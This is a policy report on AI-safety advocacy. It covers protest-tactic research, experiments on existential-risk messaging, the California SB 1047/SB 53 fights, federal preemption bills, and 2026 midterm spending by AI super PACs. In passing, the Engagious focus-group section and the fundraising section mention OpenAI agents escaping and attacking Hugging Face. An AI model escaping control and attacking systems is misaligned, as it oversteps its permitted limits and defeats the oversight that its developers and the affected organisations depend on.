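Backlash may fade too. In Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, disruptive protest had negative effects in the short term, but the organisation cautions that its other research suggests these effects do not last. A blockade might therefore hurt a bill's supporters much more in the week of the vote than six months earlier.

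### The missing test with AI groups

No published radical flank experiment appears to use AI groups. Social Change Lab said in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding proposal, that virtually no empirical research existed on how to mobilise people around AI governance.

Results from climate protest may not carry over well to AI, because a radical group can affect how people see moderates only if those people have heard of it. In the second M25 survey, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, although Social Change Lab thinks this figure is too high. AI protest is much smaller. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, about 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, held in London in February 2026. Some legislative staff may know PauseAI well even if most voters do not, so any effect might appear first among officials.

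AI activists have also used hunger strikes, which the climate experiments did not cover. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes a hunger strike by Guido Reichstadter, who demanded that Anthropic pause its work towards artificial general intelligence until safety and regulatory structures were in place. A hunger strike is extreme, but it endangers only the protester. It might create a contrast with moderate groups without causing the anger that a blocked road does, or it might seem fanatical.

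An experiment could tell some people about ARI alone, others about ARI and a group that legally campaigns for a halt, and the rest about ARI and a group that blocks the entrance to an AI company. Comparing the first condition with the other two would show whether adding any second group matters, which Simpson and colleagues could not test. The experiment would need about 800 people per condition, or 2,400 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between any two conditions.

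### The argument that catastrophic warnings distract

AI groups may also affect each other through the subjects they choose. Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction draw concern away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this argument, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that described existential risk narratives as fearmongering and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead.

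*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that public fear of AI benefits technology companies by drawing attention away from real harms and making AI seem like a single, coherent thing, which helps the companies claim authority over how to regulate it. If this is right, a safety group that sincerely warns about extinction could still weaken groups that campaign against biased hiring software.

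The argument rightly assumes that attention is limited, but "attention" may mean voters' concern, legislators' time or donors' money, and one can change without the others. Voters can become more worried about two problems at once, but a committee cannot spend the same hour on both extinction and hiring software. The House of Lords was referring to legislators' attention when it said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports.

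### Testing distraction among the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the part of the argument that concerns the public. It reports three preregistered experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

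Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

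| Question about present harms | Effect of existential headlines in an earlier experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1–10) | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
| How large would their impact be? (1–10) | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it is in the opposite direction from a distraction effect. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact narrowly missed the usual cutoff of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment's result is compatible with a true fall of up to roughly 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, so any distraction effect of this kind would be slight.

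The two experiments also differed in format, with each person in the second rating one randomly chosen statement about present harms and everyone in the third rating all of them. Rating a whole list may remind people of harms they had stopped thinking about. Chance is the simpler explanation for the failure to replicate, but repeating the second experiment exactly would help determine which explanation is right.

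People in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This counts against the strongest version of the distraction argument, in which fear of extinction displaces other worries. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, written by someone sympathetic to concerns about existential risk, treats the study as conclusive. Hoes was more cautious, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

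Her caution is justified, because participants can rate more than one harm highly. In a harder test, they would divide $100 between a charity working on AI bias and one working on catastrophic risk, or choose which of two bills their representative should support. Distraction might also occur in the news, where a newspaper may run a story about extinction in place of one about bias. Comparison with a control group that read nothing cannot measure this effect, so researchers would need to compare people who read existential headlines with people who read about immediate risks.

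Neither design would include legislators or donors, the groups many critics worry about. The former CAIP employee said funders feared that one group could use up the little time congressional staff have for AI, and the experiments with voters do not test this. Researchers could offer briefings on catastrophic risk to randomly selected legislative offices and then count how many meetings each office held on present harms. To study donors, they could vary which appeal people receive and track all their later gifts, including those to other AI causes.

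### Which warnings prompt people to act

Catastrophic warnings might have another drawback if they fail to mobilise people. In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about one of several harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised more concern. Several of these researchers work for organisations that try to influence public opinion on AI, but their result agrees with the larger trial.

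Groups that campaign on jobs or children's safety might make people more receptive to other groups' warnings about catastrophe. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, offers weak evidence of this. In July and August 2026, Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. The most effective message began with present problems such as jobs and data centres, moved on to the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. But focus groups are small, and the test had no control condition. The message also came from a single source, so the test does not show that one group's campaign about jobs would make people more receptive to another group's warning about extinction.

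### Separating diversity from popularity

Hoes and Gilardi's study and the British trial varied what people read about AI, not which organisations endorsed it. Testing whether different kinds of endorsers persuade more than similar ones requires a different design. Adding a trade union to a list of AI safety groups makes the list more diverse, but the union may also be more popular than another AI safety group would be, so either could explain any gain in persuasion.

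An example with invented numbers shows how an experiment could separate the two. Four random samples read about the same bill, with different endorsers.

| Endorsers | Share who support the bill |
|---|---|
| AI safety group B | 50% |
| Trade union | 54% |
| AI safety groups A and B | 53% |
| AI safety group A and the trade union | 60% |

The mixed pair does 7 points better than the pair of safety groups. But the union does 4 points better than group B when each endorses the bill alone, so only the remaining 3 points come from the combination. Comparing only the two pairs would make the effect of diversity look more than twice as large as it is.

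Such an experiment needs a large sample because it compares two differences. An 80% chance of detecting a combination effect of 5 percentage points would require about 12,500 people. Officials are harder to study because there are fewer of them. Even if one staff member from each of the 535 congressional offices took part, the experiment could reliably detect only combination effects of about 24 points or more.

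Researchers could ask each staff member about several bills with different endorsers, which would provide more data but might make the study's purpose obvious. They could also measure whether the office accepts a meeting about the bill. This is closer to a policy decision than a stated opinion is, although accepting a meeting doesn't commit the office to anything.

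## Case studies of AI legislation

Recent fights over AI bills show how groups behave when real legislation is at stake and companies are lobbying too. These fights are harder to interpret than experiments because each happens only once.

### California's two attempts

In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Its final version required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm from models that cost over $100 million to train. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop it and campaigned for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund brought technical knowledge, and Encode organised young people. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power, came from outside AI safety. The bill also included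 plans for a public computing cluster, which gave that group a provision of its own to promote.

The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did prominent investors and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

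Exactly a year later, he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
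| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | A share of the cost of the computing used for training | $1 million per violation |

Largely the same advocates worked on both bills, so a change of advocates does not explain the different outcome. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53. The third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, did not, but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had worked on SB 1047 for the fund, worked on SB 53 for Encode.

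SB 53's lighter duties are a better explanation for why Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047, but they don't match the reason he gave for the veto. He objected in his veto message that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, when a smaller one could be just as dangerous in a risky setting. SB 53 also applies only to very large models, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Either his stated objection was not decisive, or it mattered less to him once the duties were lighter.

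Newsom also had a stake in the second bill, SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, he sought advice from a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed that bill. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener then added similar requirements to SB 53, and Newsom's office presented the law as building on the report. The sponsors had already supported such measures, but Newsom could now adopt them as his own experts' advice.

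The industry was also less united. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and the other large developers opposed it less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047. All these changes happened together, so it is impossible to tell from two bills which change mattered most. Drafts exchanged between the sponsors, Wiener's office and the governor's office would help answer that question, especially if they showed who proposed dropping the audits.

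The sponsors' influence on later laws is easier to trace. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) finds that New York's and Illinois's transparency provisions are substantially identical to those in California's SB 53, and that a 2026 federal draft copied some of them almost word for word. But Bullock also points out that SB 53 demands little. Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a plan that describes its safety practices only in cursory and general terms.

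### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. If the ban had passed, SB 53 would have been unenforceable. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a joint letter published by the National Consumer Law Center, called the ban's scope "sweeping". The organisations that signed it described themselves as committed to civil rights, consumer protection and responsible innovation.

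Other opponents of the ban had different reasons. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes, and unions wanted states to be able to limit automated hiring and management. Conservatives such as Steve Bannon distrusted large technology companies and objected to the federal government overriding the states. AI safety groups had state bills pending and little hope of a federal law. These opponents could all reject the ban without agreeing on what a good AI law would contain.

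Some of this opposition was organised. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, says in *Unions, Consumer Advocates & Civil Society Groups Warn* that it led a campaign against earlier congressional attempts at a moratorium. But left-wing and right-wing opponents could also put pressure on the same senators without working together.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors wrote to oppose the Senate's. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on subjects such as child safety, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Its critics ranged from a dockworkers' union to Bannon. About a day after the deal became public,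 Blackburn withdrew her support and proposed removing the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

The campaign had to persuade fewer senators than that margin suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so four Republican votes were enough for a majority if every Democrat and allied independent also voted to remove the ban. Once the ban was clearly going to lose, its supporters had little reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Assessing the campaign's influence therefore depends on knowing why the first few Republicans turned against the ban.

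State officials probably account for some of them. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, so many would have objected even without a campaign, and the 17 governors belonged to the same party as the senators they needed to persuade. Some senators also had their own reasons. Blackburn had worked on children's online safety for years, and her state, Tennessee, has a law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices.

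The advocates' best claim to influence rests on the short period between the compromise and Blackburn's withdrawal. She already knew of the state officials' objections when she made the deal, so those objections alone don't explain why she abandoned it. The public change was that groups she might have expected to welcome the exemptions called them worthless. But governors and other senators may also have called her privately, and a record of her conversations that day would be much better evidence than the final vote.

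Supporters of a ban soon tried again. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language. An attempt to attach it to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This second failure makes it less likely that the July result depended only on one senator's change of mind.

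The coalition protected the states' legal power to pass AI laws when the ban failed in Congress, but it could not make states use that power, and federal pressure on them continued. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Two months later, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a Republican bill on frontier AI was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state senate.

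### An offer with something for AI safety groups

The next proposal was harder for the coalition because it also offered federal safety rules. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that her motive was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, so events as well as lobbying contributed to the bill.

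The draft would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them.

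Bullock, who works on catastrophic risks from AI, thought the draft bill's federal rules were better than any state's. Illinois, for example, requires audits but lets companies choose and pay their auditors, which he expected to reward the most lenient ones. The draft would let a federal agency license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest. He still opposed it as written because nobody could be sure how many state laws the phrase "specifically regulating" in its preemption clause would cover. If the bill preempted only the state laws on catastrophic risk that its federal rules replaced, he expected most AI safety advocates, and others such as child-safety groups, to support it or at least stop opposing it.

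Few organisations accepted the original trade. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the Act's supporters, and Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, among its critics. Demand Progress organised a letter against the Act from more than 130 groups. Another letter, signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, warned that companies would use the preemption clause in court against laws it was not meant to cover.

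In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, MacKenzie says that ARI and partners including Encode, Public Citizen and Demand Progress had collected thousands of petitions over the previous month from voters in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. ARI also launched advertisements there in the week the draft was released. The petition campaign had therefore started before the draft was public, so ARI could not have weighed the published text first, although it could guess what was coming because Obernolte's wish for preemption was well known.

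### Why a blocking coalition may struggle to bargain

Leicht argues that ARI's position followed from the alliance that had defeated the moratorium. He writes that its advertisements ignored the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. In his account, the safety groups bet that public concern about AI would bring them better offers later. They also gambled by committing themselves to allies who cared about other things. He argues that most of those allies, such as unions and child-safety groups, would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI.

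A simple example with invented scores shows the problem. A positive score means that a group prefers the proposal to current law.

| Proposal | AI safety group | Child-safety group | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws, no federal rules | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Federal frontier rules, broad preemption | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Federal frontier rules, narrow preemption | +2 | 0 | 0 |

All three groups will oppose a simple ban. A proposal that combines frontier rules with broad preemption helps the AI safety group but hurts its allies. Narrow preemption doesn't hurt the allies, so they have no reason to oppose it.

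The safety group may still be right to reject broad preemption. Suppose the bill has a 20% chance of passing with the group's support and none without it. The expected gain from supporting it is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. But if the group's angry allies stop cooperating, the chance of a simple ban later might rise from 10% to 30%, an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the group should refuse. If its support gave the bill a 50% chance of passing, the expected gain would be 1.0 and it should accept.

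Leicht himself thinks the draft was never likely to pass, which makes ARI's refusal look more reasonable. He worries mainly that a politician who cares about AI safety but is willing to make trades might see the advertisements against Trahan and decide not to propose a later bill. The example leaves out this deterrent effect, which would be hard to measure because unwritten bills leave no record. Interviewing legislators who considered co-sponsoring the draft but declined would be a reasonable start.

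ARI gives a different reason for its opposition, one based on the draft bill's content rather than on keeping allies happy. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling". He argued that states had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress had done little.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also sets out terms on which the group would accept narrow preemption. The government would have to set binding standards, require developers to test models before release, and have a fair procedure for blocking dangerous ones. It would also provide the first independent checks, because no private market for them exists yet. These conditions go far beyond what was in the June draft, so ARI may be willing to accept a deal on these terms or may be using them to refuse politely. The clearest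 test would be whether ARI supports a bill that meets most of them despite its allies' objections.

### What became of the bill

Trahan and Obernolte rewrote the safety part of the draft after seven weeks of comments and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. They left most of the draft's other subjects to separate bills. The preemption clause has changed substantially since June.

| Version | State laws that would give way | For how long |
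|---|---|---|
| June draft | Those "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | No end date |
| Trahan's outline, November | Only those less protective than the federal law | Full text unpublished in late November |

The July version would preempt fewer state laws, but permanently. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed some of the revisions but objected that preemption would begin at once, while the market for private audits would take years to develop. It also objected to letting developers decide whether to release a risky model.

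Other opponents moved further toward support. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, backed the new bill, and *ICYMI*, from Lori Trahan's office, says narrower preemption had answered the group's central concern. Encode had helped ARI collect petitions against preemption in the spring, but in *What They're Saying*, also from Trahan's office, Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, calls the new version "meaningfully better" while noting that important issues remained. Leicht also liked the new version.

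These changes suggest that the blocking coalition was more flexible than Leicht feared, at least once the offer improved, but they also support part of his argument. The nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in July were mostly AI policy groups and think tanks, and none was a union or a child-safety group. A sponsor's press release naturally quotes the friendliest responses, and groups missing from it may have been neutral. Still, there is stronger evidence that AI specialists changed their minds than that the whole alliance did.

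It is also unclear whose pressure changed the bill. Trahan credits Public Knowledge's "rigorous, good-faith feedback", but she has more reason to praise a group that came to support the bill than one that ran advertisements against her. Bullock had proposed the same kind of narrowing, and state lawmakers had criticized the same weakness in their letter. The advertisements may have made Trahan more willing to listen to polite critics, as radical flank theory would predict. Dated comments and successive drafts could show whose wording she adopted, but not why she was willing to adopt it.

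The Democrats' election victory is a strong rival explanation for the November change. They won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan published her outline on 19 November, about two weeks after the election, and proposed "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. A Democratic majority could demand this with or without ARI. The July revision came before the election, so it is better evidence that critics had an effect.

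By late November, the FRONTIER Act had not become law, and its sponsors were still rewriting it. In September, Saxena (2026) had reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package. By then, the House Science Committee had passed eleven bills containing most of the rest of the June draft, but none had reached the floor. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

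Advocates' opposition is only one possible reason for the delay. The original draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. The White House was sceptical of strict duties on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI had also dismissed the draft as a basis for discussion. These obstacles would have remained even if ARI had endorsed the draft.

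So far, ARI's decision to wait for better offers looks sound, since each version would have preserved more state laws than the one before. But waiting has also delayed federal audits of frontier developers, which have not yet begun. The delay could grow if Democrats disagree about how to proceed. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

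### Treating separate groups as one network

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It described the fellows as part of a billionaire-backed network. Critics quoted in the article feared that they would steer officials towards speculative risks and away from present harms. Horizon replied that it did not push a policy agenda. Two months later, Politico reported that technology companies were helping to pay for another set of congressional AI fellows, so the concern about outside funding was not limited to AI safety groups.

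Matsakis, also writing in October 2023, similarly described most of Washington's new AI think tanks as linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts preventing AI catastrophe among its priorities. The links varied in strength. A person familiar with the matter said that IAPS had been coordinating with another recipient of Open Philanthropy money. ARI's co-founder, by contrast, said that he was funding the organisation himself, and his link was an effective altruism student group he had helped to found at Harvard. Founders who share a student background may think alike, but that doesn't show that their groups coordinate closely enough to act as one.

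In 2025, OpenAI used a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, to subpoena at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog. OpenAI asked about their funding and any connection to Musk. Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy delivered one of the subpoenas to his home in August, and that OpenAI also demanded his private messages about SB 53.

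OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company had a right to ask who was behind Encode because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. The Future of Life Institute had taken money from him years earlier, so OpenAI's question was more reasonable for that group. None of this explains why OpenAI needed messages about a California bill for a lawsuit about its corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly expressed unease about the subpoenas.

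There is little sign that these attacks reduced the groups' influence on legislation. California's legislature passed SB 1047 the year after Politico's report, and Newsom vetoed it citing the bill's design rather than its sponsors' donors. He signed SB 53 about a month after Calvin received the subpoena. Encode was still prominent enough in 2026 for Trahan to quote its approval.

However, the groups might have achieved more without the attacks, and rising public concern about AI could have hidden a loss of influence. A better test would compare congressional offices that hosted Horizon fellows with similar offices that didn't, and check whether the host offices met AI safety groups less often after October 2023. Publicity can also help a group. The subpoenas brought Encode attention and sympathy it might not otherwise have had.

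Answering a subpoena takes lawyers and staff time, which hurts a small organisation more than a large one. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover the organisation because of the dispute. Such burdens could reduce a group's later work without changing any vote already under way.

Leicht thinks the field invites such attacks by relying on a few closely connected organisations, because opponents can easily identify them and raise money to fight them. He recommends having groups with different politics and donors. Creating more organisations with the same donors and staff would not help much, since both Politico and OpenAI looked at funding and personal ties, not just legal names.

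The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm did not sponsor SB 53, a change in the California coalition that could be a sign of lost influence. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had pointed out that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, co-founded a company that might profit from testing AI models. He gave up his stake, but the attack may have made the lobbying arm a less attractive partner. The lobbying arm may instead have preferred to concentrate on federal policy. In either case, its former lawyer was still working on SB 53 for Encode.

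## Election spending by AI groups in 2026

Some of the people who fought over AI bills also spent money to influence the election of the legislators who would vote on them. ARI's president, Brad Carson, co-founded Public First, the largest election network that favours AI rules. Public First and its main opponent, Leading the Future, both spent millions on the November 2026 midterms. So did several smaller groups that wanted AI rules but had a different idea of how to get them.

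### The networks and their money

Public First tries to build support for AI rules in both parties. It backs Democrats through one super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, and Republicans through another, Defending Our Values. Two newer super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly spend against candidates. Gage writes that they want to make the AI industry's money a political liability and make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

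The spending figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

| Network | Known backers | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, two unions of teachers and academics | $1.2 million by mid-October |
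| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | $4 million announced |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | At least $54 million |

Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would override state laws.

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4). Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic barred the group from using this money on elections. The condition may limit election spending less than it seems, because the group can use Anthropic's money for staff and issue campaigns, leaving more of other donors' money for elections.

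Spending totals vary widely. Transformer's tracker relies on filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance. By 6 November, according to Gage, it showed $44.4 million from groups that favour AI rules and $27.9 million from their opponents. The table's figures for Public First and Leading the Future alone total $117 million. They may include state races, such as Florida's election for governor, on which Leading the Future spent more than $2 million. In both the tracker and the table, the groups that favour AI rules spent more.

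Announced fundraising can also exceed the money received. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A tracker from the newsletter Citation Needed shows $75.1 million for the network's four committees.

These totals predate the post-election reports due on 3 December. The *FEC Form 3X* (2026) from MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, covers 15 October to 23 November. The AI groups' reports for the same period should identify their last-minute donors but will probably add less about advertising, because super PACs must report late advertising within a day or two.

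### Shared and opposing targets

The groups that favoured AI rules mostly chose different races. Public First concentrated on promoting candidates in primaries. Guardrails Alliance spent mainly against candidates Leading the Future had supported, and Tomorrow Together opposed six Republicans in the general election. The races below are the main ones in which several AI groups spent money or Public First backed a Republican. Most of the sums come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

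| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together against Jon Husted (R) | Husted lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
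| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance against him | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th | Public First for Scott Singer (R); Leading the Future, over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) in the primary | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

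The super PAC You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, helped Rutinel win the nomination in Colorado, and Public First attacked his Republican opponent, so each group's spending helped the other. In Ohio, two groups attacked the same senator, but cryptocurrency PACs spent more than $64 million to support him and oppose his rival. Tomorrow Together announced only $4 million for all its work, so neither group can have paid for a large share of the advertising.

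Gage names no Public First candidate whom Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together targeted, but the groups' strategies still conflicted. Tomorrow Together's attacks on Republicans improved Democrats' chances of taking the House, which wins by Public First's Republican candidates would have reduced. In Florida's 25th district, a voter who wanted both AI rules and a Democratic majority would have had to choose between Public First's candidate and the Democrat.

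Public First had a practical reason to want Republican allies. The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* reports that Republicans lost nine Senate seats, which would leave Democrats and their allies with about 56 of the 100 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so an AI law will probably still need some Republican support.

It is less clear whether Public First chose the right Republicans. Alexandra Mealer, whom it backed in Texas, had almost no public record on AI, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. A Public First representative said she had expressed "strong views" in private. The network's advertisements often avoided AI. One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, quoted Trump's praise of her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). A candidate helped this way may be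 grateful, but her victory would not show that voters wanted AI rules.

### The New York primary

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, which covers part of Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's count from FEC records is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for the two networks combined, or 42% of their primary spending. Guardrails Alliance also supported Bores, as did Dream NYC, a super PAC funded partly by employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

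Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. The result does not show that Leading the Future's attacks worked or that Public First wasted its money. In March, each network had given Transformer its own poll of the race.

| Candidate | Public First's poll | Leading the Future's poll |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% |
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% |

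At most one of the two polls is a reliable baseline for measuring the effect of later advertising. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* notes that prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead. The networks had spent $2.55 million by then, about a ninth of the eventual total, so Lasher might have won without the later money.

Even a perfect poll in March would not have separated the effects of the two campaigns. If the advertisements for Bores raised his vote share by 8 percentage points and the advertisements against him lowered it by 8, his result would be the same as if neither campaign had changed any votes. The attacks may also have helped him by making him better known. Leicht thinks the fight raised Bores's profile, and Bores said that the spending drew attention to AI.

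Leading the Future gained little, if anything, in policy terms, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in the autumn he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public First also had less at stake, since either candidate would have been a sympathetic representative, though Lasher had less experience of writing AI law. But other politicians were watching the race. According to Leicht, political operatives defended the spending on Bores as a way to stop Leading the Future from gaining a reputation for ending the careers of people it disliked. Researchers could ask legislators who considered sponsoring AI bills before and after June whether the race affected their decision.

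The primary changed fundraising more visibly. Public First Action told Axios at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, and credited a backlash against attacks on candidates like Bores. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after protests from OpenAI staff. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. The group's attacks may have raised more money for its opponents than they cost, although news about escaped AI agents probably prompted some of the donations as well.

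### Win rates in the general election

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time.

These rates mostly reflect which races the groups chose. In the March primaries, Leading the Future spent $747,550 and $511,025 on two Texas Republicans who won easily, while all three of Public First's Texas candidates went to run-offs. White argues that super PACs back near-certain winners to gain or reward loyalty and to improve their own records. According to Gage, Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. It spent the most in South Carolina, where it put between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, behind Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points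 in 2024.

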